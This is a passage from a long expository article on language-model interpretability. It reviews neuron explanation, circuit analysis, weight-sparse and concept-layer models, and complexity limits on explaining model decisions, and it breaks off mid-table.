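In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the job that Zimmermann and colleagues had given to people. GPT-4 read passages of text along with a neuron's activity at each word, and wrote a short description of what activates the neuron. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on text. The score measures how closely the predicted activity follows the real activity, with 1 for a perfect match.

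The researchers generated and scored descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, and most of the descriptions were poor. In one layer, the average score was 0.147. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the research, scores rose slowly when a larger model wrote the descriptions, but fell steeply as the model being described grew.

This result is the clearest sign in these comparisons that neurons get harder to describe as networks grow, and it seems to conflict with the results for image networks, which changed little with size. But the main image test only asked people to tell very strong activation from very weak, while GPT-4 had to predict a neuron's activity word by word. When Zimmermann and colleagues made the image test harder, its scores also fell sharply.

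A low score can also reflect the limits of the model writing the explanations. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those people wrote. Or the neuron may be the wrong unit to describe, as superposition would suggest. When the researchers searched for combinations of neurons that are easy to describe, the average score in the same layer rose from 0.147 to 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of individual neurons. This shows that part of the difficulty came from describing neurons one at a time, but because the search selected for high scores, it doesn't establish that the network uses those combinations.

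### Finding the recipient in a sentence

A list of neuron descriptions doesn't explain how a network gets from its input to its output. For that, researchers look for a circuit, the part of a network that carries out one identifiable task. A well-studied task is to complete a sentence like this one:

> After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to

The answer is "Mary". To produce it, a model has to detect that there are two people, identify John as the giver, and select the other person as the recipient.

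Language models move information between words with attention heads. At each word, a head computes a query, compares it with a key for each earlier word, and copies in a mixture of those words' values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. Feed-forward blocks, made of ordinary neurons, sit between the layers of attention heads. Each head and block adds its result to a running total, and the model uses the final total to compute a score for every possible next word.

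Researchers find out which heads matter by ablation, which means switching off part of the network and measuring what changes. For the mango sentence, they compare the model's score for "Mary" with its score for "John". If the difference is 2.0 with the whole network and 0.4 without a certain head, removing that head has reduced the difference by 80%. A less disruptive version, activation patching, replaces a head's activity with its activity on a different sentence, so the rest of the network still receives plausible values.

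Kevin Wang and colleagues used this approach in 2022 to work out the circuit in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million weights. Some heads copy the recipient's name to the end of the sentence, and others stop them from copying the giver's. Backup heads take over when researchers remove the main ones, which makes ablation harder to interpret. If removing a head causes only 10% damage, the head may be unimportant, or it may be important but have a good substitute.

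### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried the same approach on Chinchilla, a model about 600 times larger, with 70 billion weights. They studied how it picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A version with 7 billion weights chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing, compared with 68% for the large version. Some circuits therefore can't be compared across sizes, because the small model doesn't have them.

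Chinchilla has 5,120 heads (64 in each of its 80 layers) and 80 feed-forward blocks. Because each part adds its result to a running total, the researchers could calculate how much each one directly raised the score of the correct letter. They found that 32 heads and 13 blocks accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. To check this, they recorded the activity of those 45 parts on one question and inserted it while the model was answering another. The model then mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question. At least for this last step, methods developed on small models found a circuit that made up less than 1% of the network's heads and blocks.

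Explaining what the parts do was harder. The most interesting heads look back at the letters A to D and copy the correct one. The researchers could reduce these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance. In that space, the keys for the four letters sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, which suggested that the heads represent something general, such as "third item in a list".

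If so, the heads should work just as well with other labels. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the performance it should have. So the description "nth item in a list" is only partly right, because the heads also depend on the particular letters. The study also did not cover how Chinchilla determines which answer is correct, which is probably the more complicated part.

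### Tracing one prompt at a time

An attention head can take part in many unrelated tasks, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built circuits from learned features instead (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). They trained a second network to reproduce the output of a language model's feed-forward blocks using features that are rarely active, much as a sparse autoencoder does. They then replaced the blocks with this network and traced how its features affected one another. They used up to 10 million features for a small model with 18 layers, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

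In one example, the model is given the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the first letter of its acronym, N. It continues with "DAG". The tracing shows three paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads through features for producing that word's first letter to a feature for producing "DAG". A person can understand and test this explanation. When the researchers changed the strength of features in their examples, the effects on other features and on the output mostly matched what the tracing predicted.

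But with the second network in place, the small model's most likely next word stayed the same in only about half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest words. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, although the two networks may still reach those outputs in different ways.

The method also takes as given which words each head looks at, so it shows what information moves from one word to another but not why. In the acronym example, "National" seems to have hardly any effect, and the researchers suspect that it mainly influences where the heads look.

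Size also remains a problem. Each diagram covers only one prompt, and a full diagram for a short prompt can have millions of connections. The researchers cut away about 90% of the features and other nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour that the diagram explains. What remains often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, far beyond Slack and colleagues' rough limit of 100 operations.

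Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made circuit tracing available for models with published weights, and others have since measured circuits in models of different sizes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the circuits for one task contained 29% to 32% of the connections in Pythia-70M but 2.5% to 3.2% in Pythia-1.4B, which has 20 times as many weights.

The larger model has many more connections in total, so its circuits are not necessarily easier to read. If connections run between heads and blocks in the usual way, the total grows about sixtyfold from the smaller model (6 layers of 8 heads) to the larger one (24 layers of 16 heads), and the larger model's circuits would have about six times as many connections. Those circuits also reproduced the full model's predictions less well, with the measured gap rising from about 0.25 to between 0.51 and 0.65.

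### Six models and two kinds of attention

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of the attention heads matters more than size. The study compares three Pythia models with three from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion weights. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. In symbols, the output of head $i$ is

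$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i\,K_{g(i)}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{g(i)}$$

Here $Q_i$ contains the queries of head $i$, and $K_{g(i)}$ and $V_{g(i)}$ are the keys and values of its group. The number of entries in each query vector is $d$, and the softmax turns the matches between queries and keys into weights that add up to 1. Each head in Pythia forms its own group, while the 28 heads in each layer of Qwen2.5-7B share four sets of keys and values, with seven heads per set.

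Engineers introduced sharing between attention heads to save memory. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier words, and sharing them lets Qwen2.5-7B use a seventh of the space it would need if each head had its own set. If Venkatesh is right, this way of saving memory makes a model easier to interpret, unlike hashing.

The study used the recipient task and two others. In one, the model sees a random sequence in which one item follows another, and has to predict that second item when the first appears again. In the other, it completes facts such as "The capital of France is". For each task, Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, until the damage reached 80%:

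| Model | Heads in total | Recipient | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The smallest Pythia model couldn't do the repeated-sequence task at all, so its "over 20" means little. The facts column includes only facts that every model in the same family knew.

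Within each family, size has no consistent effect on the number of heads. The number rises with size for repeated sequences, but for facts it falls and then rises in Pythia. The differences between the families are much larger. Qwen2.5-7B needed 6 removals on repeated sequences, while Pythia-1.4B, a fifth of its size, needed 22. The most important heads were the same for easy and hard facts in Qwen2.5, but differed in the two larger Pythia models. When Venkatesh tested each Pythia model on all the facts it knew instead of only the shared ones, the count for Pythia-6.9B dropped from 93 to 4, which is a reason not to rely too much on any one number in the table.

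### Compact circuits or general damage

Besides their attention design, the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families differ in their training data, training methods and how they split text into tokens. Venkatesh also prompted them differently for the facts, giving Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 questions to answer. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of sharing would take matched models trained with and without it. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey of attention designs, gives grouped query attention and standard attention the same interpretability score, 6 out of 10, although this is one person's rating and mostly reflects which research tools exist.

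The counts may not be comparable either. Venkatesh explains that removing a shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. If each removal in Qwen2.5 worked this way, six removals could have disabled up to 42 of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B, or about 5%, while 28 removals in Pythia-6.9B disabled 3% of its heads. The apparent advantage on repeated sequences may therefore come entirely from what counts as one removal. This can't explain the results for facts, where a single removal in Qwen2.5-7B, affecting at most seven heads, did as much damage as 93 removals in Pythia-6.9B.

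Those results have a different weakness. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head for both the recipient task and the facts is in the first layer, and all later layers build on that layer's output. Removing the head may therefore damage everything the model does, so the damage to these two tasks doesn't show that the head does the calculations they require.

Venkatesh's controls don't rule this out. On the recipient task, removing a random head from a middle layer did no damage, which shows that the first-layer head is unusually important but not that it has anything to do with names specifically. After the first-layer head was removed, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored the wrong name higher, with the difference between the two scores falling from 1.37 to −1.03. A model that had lost most of its ability to process the sentence could also score "John" higher, because the name appears twice. A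 better control would remove the same head and test the model on unrelated tasks.

This objection applies less to the smallest Qwen2.5 model, because its decisive head for the recipient task is in the last layer. But its result for facts is unclear, because the number of removals is one in the paper's table and eight in its text.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran this kind of control on other models. They found circuits for six tasks, including addition, naming the recipient and school science questions, in five models with 2 billion to 4 billion weights. Then they removed each circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. When the circuits consisted of heads and whole feed-forward blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method of finding circuits, the difference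 was 5.4 points. For most tasks, removing the circuits hurt more than removing random parts of the same number and type, so the circuits did matter, but they mattered for nearly all the tasks and not just their own.

All five models use grouped query attention, in which heads share keys and values, so this sharing evidently doesn't guarantee a separate circuit for each task. The result doesn't directly test Venkatesh's claim, because many of the circuits consisted mostly of feed-forward blocks, which grouped query attention doesn't change.

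Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 percentage points more damage than removing another task's circuit. But the neurons that mattered varied between examples of the same task. In a typical case, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example also mattered for at least half of the others, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and blocks. Li and Subramani also tried learned features from sparse autoencoders in one model, and these behaved much like neurons.

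The researchers also followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion weights, through its training. Different examples of the same task shared the most heads and blocks early on, and fewer and fewer as training continued. The number of weights never changed, so a network's circuits can become less consistent without the network growing.

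## Language models trained to be readable

OLMo-2-1B, like most language models, was trained only to predict text, and nothing in its training discouraged its circuits from becoming less consistent. Julius Adebayo, who runs Guide Labs, blames opacity on this kind of training, arguing in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) that AI systems are becoming more opaque "precisely because of the way they are built". If he is right, a model whose training also rewards readability should be easier to follow, and comparing it with an ordinary model should show what is lost by making a model readable. OpenAI and Guide Labs have each built such language models, in very different ways.

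### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron can affect only a few others. After every training step, the researchers kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Spreading a learned feature over many neurons uses up connections, so limiting the number of connections discourages it.

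The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else held at its average activity. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Switching off only a task's circuit in the sparse model severely damaged performance on that task.

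### Nine weights that close a quotation

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark must also close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The sparse model handles this in two steps:

1. At the opening mark, a neuron in the first layer becomes active for either kind of mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head looks for the position that the first neuron has flagged and copies the second neuron's value from there. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single mark.

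The complete circuit has nine connections, so a person can check every weight. It also works for any prompt of this type, whereas each of Ameisen and colleagues' diagrams covers a single prompt. But its neurons and attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation covers only the nine that this task needs.

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One part of the network detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's value over the text so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Suppose the cut-off is 0.075. With two opening brackets in 20 tokens, the average is 0.1, and the model correctly closes both. With two in 80 tokens, the average is 0.025, so the model can be expected to wrongly close just one.

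These numbers are invented, but the researchers predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit, and the full network made it on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made it too, so reading the small circuit revealed a weakness in models that nobody had trained to be readable.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, spending about a day on each. The bracket circuit was already much harder to isolate: its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out parts with another 1,217. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a forum post summarising the work, asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Gao and colleagues concede that complex behaviour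 in more capable models would produce extremely large circuits, and that some of it may have no simple description.

### What sparse weights cost

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense one of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. If the nonzero weights are scattered, the processor either multiplies mostly zeros or uses slower circuits. On Nvidia's H100, the fast circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second and the slower ones about 60 trillion.

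Better software and training methods could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect it to close. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for the wiring that takes each weight to the right place. They conclude that nobody will be able to train the most capable models this way.

In a network of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both circuit size and predictions, because the nonzero weights can go in more places. However, the researchers could not scale past tens of millions of nonzero weights without making the network less readable.

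A sparse model might still help people understand a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense model, with a translator between the two at each layer. In one sparse model, they changed the value that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activity. The dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quote. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. These are only two examples, but they suggest that the sparse and dense models represent some things in corresponding ways.

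Later work has tried to interpret single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also counts every zero as trivially explained, so if only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, at least 99.9% of the weights count as explained. The result for nonzero weights is therefore more informative, particularly since *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes testing weights on the full range of training text instead of on one task. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) tries to avoid sparse training by splitting an existing dense model's weights into sparse parts.

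### A layer of named concepts

Guide Labs kept its model's weights dense and changed the last step before the output. It announced the model, which has 8 billion weights, in *Steerling-8B* (2026), and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it in detail in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The model writes in blocks of 64 tokens, starting each block as blanks and filling them in.

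An ordinary language model scores each possible token directly from the final running total of its layers' results, a list of numbers called the hidden state. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state, $h$, into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The first sum covers 33,732 named concepts, such as a topic or a tone of voice. Each has a direction, $K_i$, and the model estimates its strength, $k_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second sum covers 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learns for itself to capture what the named ones miss. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever neither sum captures. In its final form, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position.

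Nobody could have labelled enough text by hand to teach a model this many concepts. Madsen and colleagues had a Mistral language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had the Mistral model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller network to label the full training data of more than a trillion tokens.

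To check the names, the researchers showed people lists of words typical of 100 of the concepts. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second test of 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words. The Mistral model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of similar but wrong concepts. These ratings are good evidence that the names fit the words, but neither test measured whether Steerling-8B uses the concepts as their names suggest.

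### Splitting a score into concepts

Each token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so the model can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to it. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, 3 and 1, and the model is choosing between "racket" and "judge" in a text that mentions a court. The weights are (1, 1) for "racket" and (−1, 2) for "judge":

| Part | Share of the hidden state | Added to "racket" | Added to "judge" |
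|---|---|---|---|
| "Tennis", strength 0.9 | (1.8, 0.9) | 2.7 | 0 |
| "Courts of law", strength 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Unnamed concept, strength 0.5 | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Remainder | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total | (3.0, 1.0) | 4.0 | −1.0 |

"Racket" scores 5 points higher than "judge". The tennis concept adds 2.7 points to this lead, and the legal concept reduces it by 0.5. The unnamed concept adds 2.5, half the lead, mostly by lowering the score of "judge". The table shows that the unnamed concept mattered, but not what it represents.

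Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction the concepts explain by comparing the sizes of its three parts. For "judge", the named concepts add 0.7, the unnamed concept subtracts 2.0 and the remainder adds 0.3. Ignoring signs, the two kinds of concept make up 2.7 out of 3.0, which gives a score of 0.90. Counting only the named concepts, the score would be 0.7 out of 3.0, or 0.23. Steerling-8B scores 0.876 on this measure, but that score doesn't show how much comes from named concepts.

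### Does the model rely on its concepts?

The three parts always add up exactly to the network's hidden state, because the remainder is defined as whatever is missing. This would be true for any model, even if its hidden state were split using random directions, so whether the concepts matter depends on the training. Madsen and colleagues trained the named concepts to match the labels and the unnamed ones to cover the rest, and penalised overlap between the two. They also randomly removed the remainder during training so that the model would learn not to depend on it.

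The team could not remove the remainder altogether. In a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights, leaving it out lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from about 36% to 31%. Chance is 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. The concepts evidently missed something useful, and the team kept the remainder in Steerling-8B.

An online critique of the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to training the model on concept labels at all. It warns that a model trained to look interpretable might do so even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Madsen and colleagues can reply that each concept's contribution is part of the calculation that produces the score, but the concept's name can still be misleading. The paper gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. To discourage this,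 the team often replaced the model's estimates with the correct labels early in training, which reduces the risk but can't rule it out.

Steering offers a more direct test. The researchers added a concept's direction to the network's activity, let the model write, and had a language model rate the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality:

| Method | Concept | Quality |
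|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The directions clearly affect what the model writes, more strongly than a prompt does, but they somewhat reduce the quality of the writing. After the main training, some less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. The further training included practice at responding to steering, so the last row partly shows how well the model learned that task.

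Even a perfect concept layer would explain only the model's last step, as with GlassMol's layer of chemical concepts. It can show that "tennis" had a strength of 0.9, but not how the network computed that value from the text. The layer holds only about 4% of the model's weights. Madsen and colleagues promise answers to specific questions, such as which concepts contributed to an output, and say they don't claim to have made the whole model understandable.

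### Does the cost grow with size?

To measure what the concept layer costs, the team trained two kinds of language model, each with and without the layer. One kind predicts text a token at a time, and the other fills in blanks as Steerling-8B does. For each, they fitted the lowest loss, $L$, that a given amount of computing, $C$, could achieve:

$$L = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is negative because loss falls as computing increases. If the cost of readability grew with size, $\alpha$ would be closer to zero for models with the concept layer. Instead, it was further from zero:

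| Kind of model | Exponent without the layer | Exponent with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Filling in blanks | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that making a model readable worsens its performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with the model's size. They don't claim that models with the layer will eventually outperform those without it. The list of concepts was the same length at every size, so in the smallest network, with about 10 million weights, the layer made up 89% of the model. This probably made the small models perform unusually badly, so that the improvement with size looked steeper than it was. They estimate that the layer would make up less than 1% of a model as large as today's most capable ones.

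The paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of computing, but the models with the concept layer in these fits used between $10^{19}$ and $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 30. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much as the largest of them. It has no counterpart without the layer, so the researchers could compare it only with a prediction from the small models. Their better method predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The layer's performance penalty didn't grow within the range they measured directly, but whether it stays small at 8 billion weights can be judged only by extrapolation.

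### Four measures of readability

The same study tracked four measures of readability, and all four improved with computing in both kinds of model. The researchers also used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's results:

| Measure | Better when | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting the labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
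| Share of the score that comes from concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it favours (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

These predictions use only the total amount of computing. A second method, which uses the number of weights and the amount of text separately, predicted an overlap of 0.62, so the actual value fell between the two forecasts.

The trends are encouraging, but the researchers chose the measures themselves. Training directly targets the first three, and larger models usually get better at whatever they train on. The fourth, the match between names and tokens, had no training target of its own in the scaling study, but the same Mistral model named the concepts and judged the match, which may have inflated the scores. None of the four measures tests whether a person can predict what the model will do.

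Steerling-8B's error of 0.002 in detecting concepts is also less impressive than it looks, because it is an average over all 33,732 named concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a passage has about eight labels, as in the researchers' tests of their labelling network, a program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have an error of about 0.0023, which is only slightly higher.

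More training does not always help either. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose sharply in the last third of the main training run. Further training brought it down to 1.55, but training the model to follow instructions raised it again, to 2.86. The other measures stayed level or improved slightly.

### Steerling-8B and its peers

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The table shows average benchmark scores for the basic models and for the versions trained to follow instructions, which took a different set of tests:

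| Model | Basic version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six other basic models average 57.8. Steerling-8B scores about 11% below that, in line with the paper's description of it as within roughly 10% of its peers. It beats two of them but is nearly 16 points behind the best. The gap is wider among the instruction versions, where Steerling-8B scores about 26% below the average of the other five.

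It's unclear how much of either gap comes from the concept layer. Steerling-8B was trained with less computing power, and its developers also report mistakes that had little to do with readability. They blanked out too much of the text late in training, which hurt the model's general knowledge, and included too little mathematics and code. A better-run project might have done better with the same layer. But the comparison can't show that the layer does no harm to performance, because the other models also differ in data, design and training.

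Eight billion weights is also far fewer than the largest models of 2026 have. Mistral's Large 4 has about 125 times as many. Madsen and colleagues argue that their results make a readable frontier model feasible, and they hope to expand the vocabulary to millions of concepts. More concepts might leave less information in the unnamed part, but people would also have more to check.

Outsiders can run Steerling-8B and test its concepts, but Guide Labs released it without the training code, which makes the scaling study harder to repeat. The most useful next experiment would be to train a model of the same size on the same data without the concept layer. Steerling-8B's main training run took 320 graphics processors about three weeks, so a large laboratory could easily afford this experiment.

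## Proofs and arguments that some opacity cannot be removed

Steerling-8B scores below most comparable models, but this doesn't prove that readable models must perform worse, because a better design might close the gap. An argument that some opacity is unavoidable has to cover designs that nobody has tried. Computer scientists have looked for such an argument by asking how long a program with full access to a model's weights would need to explain a single decision.

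### The fewest inputs that settle a decision

A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values fix the output, whatever values the other inputs take. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) describe a hypothetical journal whose model rejects any paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Those two features are a sufficient reason for the rejection. The full set of inputs is always a sufficient reason too, so the informative one is the smallest.

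For a linear model, a person can find it by sorting. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 4, and an applicant scores 8:

| Input | Weight | This applicant | Possible fall in the score if the input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 6 | Yes | 6 |
| Missed payments | −5 | No | 5 |
| Owns a home | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Recently moved | −2 | Yes | 0 |
| Has savings | 3 | No | 0 |

The score is 4 points above the cut-off, so the approval stands if the inputs left free can't lower the score by more than 4. With every input free, the score could fall by 15. Fixing the steady job reduces that to 9, and also fixing the clean payment record reduces it to 4. The lender would therefore approve anyone with a steady job and no missed payments. Barceló and colleagues prove that fixing inputs in this order always gives a smallest sufficient reason.

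Sorting works because each input's effect doesn't depend on the other inputs. Without that property, the obvious method is to try every set of inputs. Fifty yes-or-no inputs have $2^{50}$ sets, and testing a set means fixing its inputs and running the model on every combination of the others, which are free to vary. Each input can be fixed, free and "yes", or free and "no", so the whole search takes $3^{50}$ runs, about $7 \times 10^{23}$. At a billion runs per second, it would take about 23 million years.

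### Trees, linear models and networks

A faster method may exist even when a known search is slow. Complexity theory addresses this by sorting problems into classes. PTIME contains the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, and coNP contains those for which it can check a counterexample that quickly. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains problems that would be in NP if programs could solve other NP problems in one step, and #P contains problems of counting solutions. "Complete" problems are the hardest in their class. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast methods, but nobody has proved it. The results below depend on this and similar assumptions.

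Barceló and colleagues classified four questions about models with yes-or-no inputs:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the output? | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | PTIME | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
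| How many cases with these fixed inputs get a "yes"? | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks are the hardest to explain on the first three questions and tie with linear models on the fourth, though a program can approximate the count quickly for linear models but not for networks. Trees and linear models can't be ranked against each other overall, because each is easier on one question.

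A program can't always quickly find the shortest sufficient reason for a decision tree's output. This is surprising, because the path to a leaf is already a sufficient reason. But the path may include questions that made no difference. Suppose a tree first asks about savings and then, on both branches, approves anyone with a steady job. The path for an employed saver includes both answers, although the job alone is enough for approval. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points to evidence that explanations from supposedly interpretable models can be arbitrarily redundant. A program can quickly remove unnecessary answers from a path one at a time, but the reason that remains may not be the shortest.

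Barceló and colleagues prove that, for networks whose weights have a limited number of digits, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with six, assuming that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes doesn't collapse. Their method can't show such a difference between networks with more similar depths.

A refused loan applicant often wants to know the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews results on such explanations and finds that they are often hard to compute. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, even approximate answers are hard to compute. A law that entitled every applicant to the smallest change might therefore require something that a lender could guarantee with a single decision tree or a linear model, but not with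 a neural network.

### Many small trees or a few large ones

Combining simple models can make them as hard to explain as a network. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, asked how much of this comes from the number of models in an ensemble and how much from their size. They also included Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs:

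| Question | Ensemble of trees or linear models | Fixed number of trees | Linear models needed to make it this hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | NP-complete | PTIME | 2 |
| Smallest sufficient reason | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | NP-hard | 5 |
| Checking a sufficient reason | coNP-complete | PTIME | 2 |
| Counting cases | #P-complete | PTIME | 1 |
| Shapley values | #P-hard | PTIME | 1 |

The questions stay hard in general even when every model in the ensemble is limited to a small fixed size. Reducing the number of trees makes them easier, because each input reaches one leaf in each tree and a program can go through the combinations of leaves. With $k$ trees of $m$ leaves each, there are at most $m^k$ combinations. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million, while 100 trees with three leaves each have up to about $5 \times 10^{47}$, although both ensembles have 300 leaves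 in total.

"PTIME" in the middle column is therefore a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because the exponent in the running time grows with the number of trees. This growth is probably unavoidable, since in a finer classification checking a sufficient reason is coW[1]-complete and counting cases is #W[1]-complete.

Bassan and colleagues advise engineers to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. The shallowest trees, with one question each, are an exception because together they form an additive model. When the inputs are yes-or-no, the sorting method works for any number of these trees.

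Two linear models are hard to explain together because they can jointly require an exact total. If one requires a sum of at least 1,000 and the other at most 1,000, both output yes only when the sum is exactly 1,000. Deciding whether some choice of inputs reaches an exact total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. But the problem is hard only when the weights have many digits. With small whole-number weights, a program can solve it by going through the inputs one by one and keeping a list of every total they can reach.

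### Adding interactions to an additive model

The additive models that did well on the fraud data fall between these extremes. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, studied additive models whose curves are small neural networks. Without interactions, the number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient reason grows only in proportion to the model's size. Adding terms for groups of inputs, even groups of bounded size, makes the problem $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks.

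The difficulty comes from overlapping groups of inputs. If age interacts with income and income with debt, a program has to consider all three together. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem becomes manageable again when the linked inputs form small, separate clusters. The number of pairs alone doesn't guarantee this, because twenty pairs could form a single chain through 21 inputs or fit into a few clusters of four.

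They trained models with such clusters on nine data sets and compared their method with the usual one, which starts from all the inputs and deletes them one at a time for as long as the output stays certain. Four of the results were:

| Data | Inputs in the smallest reason | Inputs left after deletion | Time for the smallest reason | Time for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO loans | 21% | 55% | 710 seconds | 2,991 seconds |
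| COMPAS | 20% | 32% | 40 seconds | 1,334 seconds |
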